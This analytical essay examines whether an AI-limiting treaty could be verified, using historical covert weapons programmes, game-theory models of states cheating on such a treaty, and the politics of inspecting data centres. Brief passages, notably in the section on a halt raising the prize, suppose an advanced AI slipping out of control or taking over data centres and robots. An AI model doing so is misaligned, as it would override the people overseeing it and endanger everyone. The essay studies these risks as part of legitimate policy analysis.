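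Scientists also lobbied for the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, wanted money for modern biotechnology, in which the Soviet Union lagged badly. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would not fund ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Researchers who lost their funding to an AI ban might make a similar pitch to their defence ministry.

The Soviet case also gives a rough value for q, the yearly chance that one person on a secret project reports it. If the staff averaged half its peak of 65,000 between 1972 and 1989, they did about 550,000 person-years of work before the first defection, so q would be around 1 in 550,000. A project with 1,000 people would then have less than a 1 per cent chance of exposure in five years. But many of the staff may not have known what their work was for. If only 5,000 at a time understood it, q would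 be about 1 in 85,000, and the same project's chance of exposure would be about 6 per cent. One defection is weak evidence for a rate, and AI researchers today travel and talk to foreigners far more than Soviet weapons scientists could. Still, both values are close to or below the most pessimistic one considered earlier.

### Iraq after Osirak

Iraq signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in 1975 France agreed to sell it a research reactor, known as Osirak. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it started running.

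Iraq's Osiraq reactor would have been a poor route to a bomb. Reiter points out in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that French technicians were always on site and could report any misuse to the country supplying the fuel. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without anyone noticing. The US Congressional Research Service estimated that even if Iraq evaded every inspection, it would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough for one warhead.

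Using new Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. She calls Iraq's earlier efforts "directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). In a passage reprinted by the New Statesman, she writes that in September 1981, three months after the attack, Iraq set up a secret programme with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam Hussein. Reiter, who relies partly on memoirs by Iraqi scientists that disagree in places, says the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

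The attack also delayed Iraq, because without the reactor its scientists had to enrich uranium, which Braut-Hegghammer describes as a harder and slower route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet she judges that after ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

Iraq stayed in the treaty throughout. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who came to run the programme, told Saddam Hussein that leaving would give away their intentions: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." International inspectors kept checking Iraq's declared uranium at the Tuwaitha research centre while scientists in other buildings there worked on enrichment. The secret lasted until 1991, when Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. A defector helped the inspectors find the equipment, and they dismantled the programme. The discovery led the International Atomic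 Energy Agency (IAEA) to write the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

Some people still consider the Osirak attack a success. Israeli specialists quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* (1990) said that without it Iraq would already have had enough plutonium for nuclear weapons, but Reiter's evidence about the French technicians makes that unlikely. There is also reason to doubt that the attack created Iraq's ambition. Saddam Hussein publicly called the reactor purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon in 1975, and a US intelligence assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), judged that the attack was a significant setback but probably hadn't changed his long-range aims. Iraq was also at war with Iran, so it might have started a secret programme anyway. The safest conclusion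 is that the attack closed one route to a bomb and sped up a secret effort to find another.

In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target country's programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want the weapon. On this view, the United States and China would be the worst targets for any plan to bomb data centres. The attack on Osirak also destroyed the part of Iraq's programme that foreigners could see best, which left them less able to monitor the programme.

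### Iran's undeclared enrichment sites

Iran joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 and began secret work on uranium enrichment in 1985. The work stayed out of public view for 17 years, until August 2002, when an exiled opposition group revealed a large plant under construction at Natanz. Iran had designed it for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

Building the Natanz plant in secret was arguably legal, because the rules Iran had accepted required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran clearly broke the rules in other ways, such as by testing centrifuges with uranium it had not reported. A similar grace period in an AI treaty would be disastrous, because 10,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's training limit in three days.

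Iran's next secret plant, at Fordow, was inside a mountain and had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges. Work there had been under way for roughly three years when the American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier, probably because it had learned that the three governments knew. American officials said they had been following the site for years, so intelligence agencies may find a project long before they tell anybody.

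Pressure on Iran had mixed results. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised work on weapon design in 2003, soon after the exposure of Natanz and the American invasion of neighbouring Iraq. But it kept enriching uranium. It accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal and broke them after the United States withdrew in 2018.

A third site shows that inspectors may learn little about a plant even after a state declares it. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report from November 2026, when the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material.

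Inspectors have also lost track of the uranium they used to monitor. Before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That is not far short of the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. As with the attack on Osirak, the bombing destroyed a lot of equipment but left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

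### South Africa gives up its bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It decided to develop them in 1974, finished its first device in 1979 and eventually had six. Perhaps 1,000 people worked on the programme over its lifetime. South Africa had not yet signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the secret programme did not violate it. A Soviet satellite detected its test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977, and other governments suspected a weapons programme from then on but did not know how many bombs it had.

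President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office in 1989. Technicians took the bombs apart, South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and de Klerk told the world about the bombs only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that was left and found no sign that any was missing.

South Africa had been under international sanctions for years, but by 1989 its leaders also had less to fear, because Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. Iraq's leader, by contrast, responded to an attack by telling his chief physicist that he needed something to deter Israel. These two cases suggest, but don't prove, that pressure works better when a government feels safe enough to give in.

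South Africa's nuclear disarmament would be hard to repeat with AI. Inspectors could measure the country's uranium, which can't be copied. A government that confessed to a secret AI system could hand over its chips, but it couldn't prove that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

### The papers that stopped appearing

Secrecy can reveal a project. Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see whether foreign scientists had responded to his work on uranium. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union must build one too. The Americans had stopped publishing partly because Leo Szilard had campaigned for it.

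Flerov was right, but historians doubt that his letter was decisive when Stalin approved a small research programme that September. Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb.

Scientists' public statements can also be informative. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how the American agent Moe Berg attended a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg in December 1944, with orders to shoot him if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg heard no such sign and let him live. The Allies later learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

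Flerov's method worked because fission was a small field and nearly all its leading figures stopped publishing at about the same time. AI research is a much bigger field, and its top companies already keep many of their methods secret. Suppose that 5,000 researchers publish regularly and that 10 per cent of them stop each year because they change jobs, have children or retire. Twenty people who left for a secret project would be hidden among 500 others, unless they all came from one speciality or one city.

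How much inspectors could learn from researchers' silence would also depend on the treaty's rules. Under the MIRI draft, everyone would stop publishing restricted research at about the same time, so silence on those subjects would not be evidence of a secret programme. Inspectors could look only for people who also stopped publishing in permitted fields. Under Plan A, companies would keep publishing, so a well-known team that stopped would be much more conspicuous.

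### How a secret AI project would differ

The figures for AI below describe a cluster at the bottom of MIRI's range for covert projects.

| Programme | Physical footprint | People | Civilian use of the technology | Time to a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 40 to 50 sites and a test island | About 65,000 | Vaccines and other medicines | Had older weapons from the start; engineered strains not stockpiled by 1990 |
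| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Enrichment plants and workshops | About 7,000 scientists | Research and power reactors | Unfinished after 10 years |
| Iranian enrichment | Large underground halls | No reliable public figure | Reactor fuel | No known bomb after 40 years |
| South African nuclear weapons | An enrichment plant and a few weapons buildings | About 1,000 in total | Reactor fuel | 5 years to the first device |
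| Covert AI project with 10,000 H100s | One building of about 2,000 square metres, using 10 megawatts | Perhaps tens or hundreds | Most of the software industry | Days to months for a training run; unknown for superintelligence |

The most worrying difference between secret weapons programmes and a covert AI project is how much time inspectors have to find them. Iraq hid its programme for a decade without building a bomb, so inspectors found it very late but still in time. If a covert AI project stayed hidden for three years, about as long as Fordow did, 10,000 chips could complete almost four training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Whether that would be enough for anything dangerous depends on how good the project's methods were.

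AI is easier to monitor than biology in one respect, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, whereas a weapons scientist can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. Chips resemble enriched uranium in this way. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium because producing them takes large, visible plants, while a small laboratory can do the final work on a weapon.

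AI research is similarly split between visible training runs and small experiments that are hard to see. But even a well-designed bomb needs several kilograms of uranium or plutonium, whereas a better algorithm can cut the number of chips a project needs by a factor of ten or more. Hidden experiments could therefore shrink the training runs that inspectors are able to see.

None of these programmes faced anything like the inspections that AI treaty drafters propose. The biological treaty had no inspectors, and inspectors in Iraq before 1991 mostly checked what the government had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems had no known major failures, while weaker ones repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. Even in those cases, other countries discovered the secret programmes, or the governments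 abandoned them, before they produced a nuclear weapon. This supports strict inspection, though Baker wrote before the IAEA lost access to Iran's bombed sites. Allison and Herzog add that the big improvements in detection came after crises, and MIRI doubts that the world would survive a crisis involving ASI.

### The programmes nobody found

A defector, a lost war, an exile group and a president's confession exposed the four programmes, rather than routine inspections. The best counterexample is North Korea, where IAEA inspectors analysed plutonium samples in 1992 and found that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted.

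These are also only the programmes that outsiders know about. Suppose many secret programmes begin together, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered in any year that it is still hidden. After ten years, about 40 per cent would have been discovered, having stayed hidden for five years on average. Once all of them had been discovered, the average would be 20 years. Historians who counted only the cases known after ten years would therefore underestimate the average time to discovery by a factor of four.

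The record of nuclear weapons is probably fairly complete, since countries usually test a bomb or want their enemies to know about it. Countries don't need to reveal biological weapons in this way. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a 900-page book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, reports that the two researchers still could not establish why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to use them on. If so much about the largest known programme is still unknown, a smaller one could easily have escaped notice.

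The known cases also leave out violations that the treaties deterred. Some officials must have considered a secret programme and dropped the idea because they expected inspectors to catch them, and they had little reason to write that down. The record therefore lacks some of the treaties' successes as well as some of their failures, and nobody knows whether more successes or failures are missing.

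## When a state gains by cheating

The governments that ran secret weapons programmes evidently thought the weapons were worth the risk of exposure. Whether the United States or China would run a secret AI project depends on a similar calculation, except that a government that builds an AI it can't control would suffer along with everyone else. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have built simple models of this choice, which can't predict what a real government will do but help show which beliefs would matter most.

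### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other helps, but a hunter who tries for the stag without help catches nothing. Cooperation is therefore stable if the hunters trust each other, but without that trust both will hunt rabbits.

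The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that if the danger is high enough, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, which is the model that people who think a treaty is hopeless usually have in mind. Suppose a state would gain W from building a superintelligence it controls and would lose D if it lost control, which happens with probability q. If the rival has stopped, building is worthwhile only when (1 − q)W is greater than qD, that is, when q is below W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

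The harm from losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a rival that has stopped can't win. But if the rival is building, the danger exists anyway, and a state that stops only gives up its chance of winning. Each state should therefore stop or race, whichever it expects the other to do.

The argument depends on how leaders value the outcomes. One commenter pointed out that a leader might value winning as much as they fear doom, since the winner could shape the whole future. The threshold would then be 50 per cent. The commenter added that a leader might also hope to escape death from old age. The post's author doubted that government leaders take life extension into account, although the heads of AI companies might.

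Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI and each chooses between careful and rushed development. Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, and that a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a rushed one. Rushing against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, which is worth 30. If rushing also creates a shared danger that reduces each country's payoff by less than 30, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is more than 30, careful development by both is stable.

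Repeated choices can make cooperation easier even in a prisoner's dilemma, because countries also earn something from AI in the years before AGI arrives. In the same example, suppose the shared danger lowers a country's payoff by 10, so rushing has a net benefit of 20. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in any round, careful development is stable as long as it earns about 1 more per round than rushing does. If the chance is 50 per cent, careful development has to earn 20 more per round. A treaty would thus be easier to keep while AGI seemed far away. But careful development may not earn more in the meantime, since rushing also produces useful products sooner.

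A state that is behind has a stronger reason to cheat, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and compare the cost of a catastrophe with the value of a safe win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race whose outcome depends mostly on ability, their formulas give these results:

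| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90 per cent of the time when both behave alike. The leader would pause, whatever its rival did, once a catastrophe was about as bad as a safe win was good. The other state would keep racing until a catastrophe was 3.7 times as bad, because cutting corners would be its best chance of catching up. However, a state that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence first, but does so more safely. The results therefore apply better to a slowdown than to a halt lasting decades.

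*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence, that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race. A race for that advantage could start a war between great powers, and the winner might lose control of the system or undermine its own democracy. A state that mainly wants to survive should therefore prefer cooperation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

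### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which no team stops. Each team has a random ability level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the team's chosen safety level. If the AI is not safe, there is a disaster.

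A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ is 2, so ability matters more than skimping on safety. If two bitter enemies know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by half a point. It also adds one point to the risk of disaster if that team wins, which happens half the time. These effects cancel out, so neither team gains by skimping. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do. All five cut safety to 0.4.

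The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Information makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. But when enmity is low and ability matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's ability than if each knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many others.

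More recent work supports the point about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In a large enough market, the firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of doom.

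The 2013 model gives the teams no way to agree to stop, so its result about information does not necessarily count against inspections under a treaty. Inspectors might make a race worse by revealing that two countries were almost level, but under a treaty they would also reveal whether anyone was racing at all, which could prevent the race. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can interfere with building trust.

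### A simple test for cheating

Once a treaty is in force, a government considering a secret project can compare what it might gain with what it might suffer. Let p be the chance that other states detect the project in time to stop it, and w the chance that it succeeds if they don't. Success means building an AI powerful enough to bring a gain of G, but there is a chance r that this AI causes a catastrophe instead, with a loss of H. The punishment for a project that others detect is S. Cheating pays when

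(1 − p) w [(1 − r)G − rH] > pS.

The left side is the expected gain from a project that stays hidden, after allowing for catastrophe, and the right side is the expected punishment. In the table, H is ten times G.

| Detection (p) | Success if hidden (w) | Catastrophe (r) | Punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0% | More than 0.025G |
| 20% | 50% | 0% | More than 2G |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | More than 0.9G |
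| Any | Any | Above 9.1% | None |

If inspectors are good and secret projects usually fail, a mild punishment is enough to deter cheating. If a project has a good chance of both staying hidden and succeeding, the punishment has to outweigh the benefit of world leadership, and few governments could credibly threaten a nuclear power with that. A 5 per cent chance of catastrophe cuts the necessary punishment by more than half. Once that chance, r, exceeds one in eleven, a state can expect to lose by cheating even if nobody would ever find out. This threshold comes from the same calculation as the forum post's, but it assumes that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, rather than nine times.

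The estimates for p and w are rough, as the evidence on hidden chips shows, and G is at least as uncertain. In an essay published by Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or defend itself perfectly against them. If he is right, the winner couldn't safely invade another nuclear power, and G is smaller than many people in the AI race assume. But leaders who expected total dominance might still cheat, because they would act on their own estimate of G.

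A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could gain from Plan A even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down. That slowdown is a reason for China to sign, but China would get the same benefit by complying. If discovery of the project ended the deal, China would lose the benefit, so the test should include that loss in the punishment for cheating. The objection is stronger as a warning that a country might sign without ever intending to comply.

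The test also treats a government as a single decision-maker with fixed odds of success and detection. A real government can choose the size of its project, and a bigger project is more likely to succeed but also easier to find. Its defence ministry may want a project that its finance ministry would reject, or its scientists may play down the danger to get funding, as Soviet biologists did by playing up the military value of their work.

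### The fear that the other side is cheating

The test's biggest omission is a state's fear that its rival is already cheating. The test counts a state that keeps its promise as safe, but that state could lose a race it didn't know about if its rival has a secret project.

Suppose a government thinks there is a chance f that its rival is cheating. To keep the sums simple, ignore detection and punishment, and assume that every secret project succeeds in building a powerful AI. If both states have one, each is equally likely to finish first, and losing is as bad as winning is good. When the rival is honest, cheating is worth (1 − r)G − rH, as before. When the rival is cheating, the risk of catastrophe is there anyway, and a project of one's own turns certain defeat into an even chance of victory, which is worth (1 − r)G. Cheating therefore pays when

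f > 1 − (1 − r)G ÷ (rH).

If H is again ten times G, the results are:

| Chance that the AI causes catastrophe (r) | Suspicion above which cheating pays (f) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 15% | 43% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 30% | 77% |

At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a government would not cheat if it trusted its rival completely, but it would if it were only 85 per cent sure that its rival would comply. This seriously weakens the argument that shared danger will hold a treaty together, because some prominent experts put the risk at about 10 per cent. Shared danger is a much better safeguard if leaders think the risk is 30 per cent, since each would then cheat only if fairly confident that the other was cheating.

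These figures probably overstate the temptation to cheat. A suspicious government could ask for an inspection or leave the treaty openly instead of starting a secret project that might be detected. Even so, inspectors have to reassure governments that comply as well as deter cheating, and the Soviet Union's mistaken suspicions about American biological weapons suggest that reassuring them is hard.

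### How quickly a rival can respond

A state that discovers cheating can restart its own development. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine when this threat is enough to make two rivals hold back. They model firms, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, while safety research advances at a steady but slower pace. Whenever the better AI is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

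Suppose safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race, and racing raises a firm's profits at a rate of 30 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at 20 per cent. If the risk from getting ahead of safety is below 5 per cent a year, the firms can't sustain a slower pace. Between 5 and 15 per cent, both racing and holding back are stable, as in a stag hunt. Above 15 per cent, an all-out race is no longer stable, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't.

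In the middle range, whether holding back is stable depends largely on how soon each firm sees what the other is doing. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead that it keeps even after its rival starts racing too. If the firms in this example discount future profits by 15 per cent a year, a risk of 6 per cent a year makes holding back stable only when each would see a breach within about a year. At a risk of 10 per cent, holding back is stable even if a breach would go unseen for nearly six years.

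AI may change much faster than the example assumes. If all the yearly rates were ten times as high, the tolerable delays would be a tenth as long, so the one-year limit would become about five weeks. Inspectors who took three years to find a hidden data centre would then be far too slow, unless the danger was great enough to restrain both sides by itself. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators working inside the company.

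*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, studies a race in which stopping is permanent. If one firm stops, the other can win the market by holding out slightly longer. When each learns quickly that the other has stopped, holding out adds only a small lead, which limits how far both will race into danger.

### Cheating just above the limit

People who are less worried about covert projects often argue that the United States and China would sign a treaty only if both feared AI, and that frightened governments wouldn't secretly build what they feared. Sceptics object that greater fear would lead governments to agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain by going slightly beyond it, so they would cheat anyway.

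Suppose that one step beyond the limit gives a state an advantage worth 3, sets its rival back by 3, and adds a danger that harms each of them by 2. Together they would lose 4, so they agree to forbid the step. But a state that takes it alone gains 3 and loses 2, so it ends up 1 better off. Lowering the limit may not help, because the first step beyond it would then be less dangerous and, if its advantage is the same, even more tempting.

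The objection is right that shared fear doesn't remove every reason to cheat, but it fails when the next step is so dangerous that the harm to the cheating state outweighs the advantage. In the example, that happens once the harm to each state exceeds 3. An AI that could improve itself without human help might be such a step, but nobody knows exactly where that point lies, and two governments could disagree about whether they had reached it.

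Small violations also bring small gains, so the punishment doesn't have to be enormous. With an even chance of detection, any punishment worse than 1 would deter the step in the example. A state that hoped to get far ahead through many small steps would risk detection at each one. If each step had an independent 20 per cent chance of detection, the state would have about an 11 per cent chance of taking ten undetected.

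Defenders of a treaty add that countries sometimes keep their promises even when they would gain by breaking them. That is true, but the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons, so it isn't safe to rely on this. A limit as low as MIRI's also gives some protection, because a state that slightly exceeded it would get an AI no better than those that already existed.

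### What a halt does to the prize

If all declared development stops, even a small secret project can end up with the best AI in the world. Suppose a project starts level with everyone else and improves its AI by 50% a year, on some measure of ability. After four years, its AI is about five times as good (1.5⁴) as the models everyone else is still using. If declared companies had instead doubled the ability of their models every year, those models would be 16 times as good as at the start, and the secret project's AI would be less than a third as good as theirs.

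A strict halt therefore raises both G and w in the test for cheating. Suppose p is 50 per cent and r is zero. If w is 30 per cent under a halt, the punishment has to exceed 0.3G. If w is 5 per cent under Plan A, the punishment only has to exceed 0.05G, and G is probably smaller too because the cheat's lead would be smaller.

Other countries could also respond faster under Plan A, since their laboratories would already be running. After a long halt, they might have to bring back researchers who had moved to other jobs and restart idle data centres. That delay would weaken the threat of a renewed race, which Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on heavily.

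Plan A's published research would offset some of this by helping the secret project catch up. If the plan also succeeds in making AI safer, r also falls for a state that cheats. With H at ten times G, cutting r from 9 to 2 per cent raises the value of an undetected success from almost nothing to 0.78G. The shared danger would therefore do least to keep states in the deal near the end, when safe superintelligence was within reach and a successful cheat would be more likely to dominate the world than to destroy it.

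This comparison leaves out some advantages of a halt. A secret project that builds a very capable AI still needs a way to turn it into power. Under Plan A, the world would have huge data centres and many robots that the AI might take over or its owners might seize. After a strict halt, the project might have to build factories and weapons first, and other countries would have a better chance of noticing those. If the treaty also stopped the production of new AI chips, the project's hardware would gradually wear out.

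Which plan gives a cheating state the better chance depends largely on what an advanced AI could do with a small number of chips, and no one has good evidence on this. A halt makes a secret project very valuable if the AI could quickly give its owner a decisive weapon, but looks much safer if the AI would need years of visible industrial construction to do so.

### Promising not to use a lead

A government could also make its rivals less afraid of losing the race. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They mainly want to prevent a rival from attacking before the United States gets such an AI, but the same promise could also reduce rivals' temptation to cheat.

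In the suspicion calculation, losing was as bad as winning was good. If r is 15 per cent, a government gains by cheating once it is more than 43 per cent sure that its rival is cheating. If the rival's restraint made losing harmless, that threshold would rise to 60 per cent. Restraint would not reduce a government's desire to win for its own sake, since winning would be worth just as much.

The promise is hard to make believable. A president could declare that America will respect other countries' sovereignty, and would suffer some embarrassment for breaking his word, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited. The gains from domination could also be so large that an aggressive government would pretend to be restrained until it was able to dominate. Even a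 sincere president can't guarantee what a successor will want, or what he will want himself once total dominance is possible.

They therefore also look for ways to make domination difficult or impossible, not merely embarrassing. These include writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour, and building hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain abilities. Some of the stronger options depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

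Making a promise of restraint credible is easier if rivals are uncertain to begin with. Suppose a Chinese leader sees a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy China's government. The combined chance is 12.5 per cent. An American promise that halved the last figure would cut the total to about 6 per cent, even if the leader still had many doubts about American intentions. Patell and Guest accept that if a rival were certain of American dominance, credible restraint would be hard to achieve and might need technical breakthroughs as well as major changes in policy.

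## Whether the United States and China would accept inspection

Even if both governments wanted a treaty, they would have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres and laboratories. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think the risks of such access help explain why arms control is so rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. Each side has to see enough to judge whether the other is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and spies can't establish compliance from outside, and when inspectors have to enter buildings where people do both banned and permitted work.

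Missile silos are fairly easy to monitor because they are large, stationary and distinctive. Biological facilities are much harder to monitor because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system, although negotiators also disagreed about biodefence and export controls.

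A big AI data centre is easy to recognise, but its chips may serve a chatbot, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do secret government work.

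### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

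Suppose a country had 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose at random which ones to visit. With three visits, they would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site. With seven, the chance would be 55 per cent.

A seismologist could calculate figures like these, but could not decide whether a 28 per cent chance was enough to deter cheating, or whether doubling it justified four more trips by foreign officials who might be spies. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. The negotiators never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

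Opponents of a complete ban on nuclear tests also used uncertainty to argue against it. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification on muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how well it would work, because that depended on the geology, the construction and the other traces a tester would leave. Opponents assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

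An AI treaty would provoke a similar argument about hidden chips. MIRI's guess for a covert project ranges from 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, so the treaty's opponents in the Senate could cite the high end and its supporters the low end.

### When better monitoring makes a deal harder

Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, tests his argument on a fairly modest agreement. The United States and China would both keep developing AI, but would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let monitors check it. This would give each country warning of what the other was doing, which could suit both if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. But a country that expected its lead to be decisive would have no reason to warn its rival.

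Better monitoring technology ought to make such an agreement easier, since inspectors could learn more while intruding less. But software that can detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless data. Regular reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computers are. An intelligence agency could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use. It could also store them until better AI can analyse them.

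Daley describes a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use this doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government fear spying even more.

Suppose access is measured from 0 to 10. The inspecting country needs at least 4 to feel confident, and the inspected country will tolerate up to 6, so they can agree on anything from 4 to 6. Then new software extracts more information from the same data. The inspecting country now needs only 3, but the inspected country worries about what else the software might find and will tolerate only 2, so they can no longer agree. If the inspected country had still tolerated 6, they could have agreed on anything from 3 to 6.

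Daley gives good reasons to think the bad outcome is possible, but no measurements of how likely it is. The likelihood probably depends on what inspectors ask for, because a count of chips in a building reveals much less about a laboratory's work than a year of experiment logs.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the monitoring system itself to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, rather than relying on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. For instance, a device might report only that a cluster had stayed below the agreed amount of computing. The inspected country should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown that filterability would work for a whole treaty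 against a hostile state. It also could not stop an intelligence agency from combining the results with information from elsewhere.

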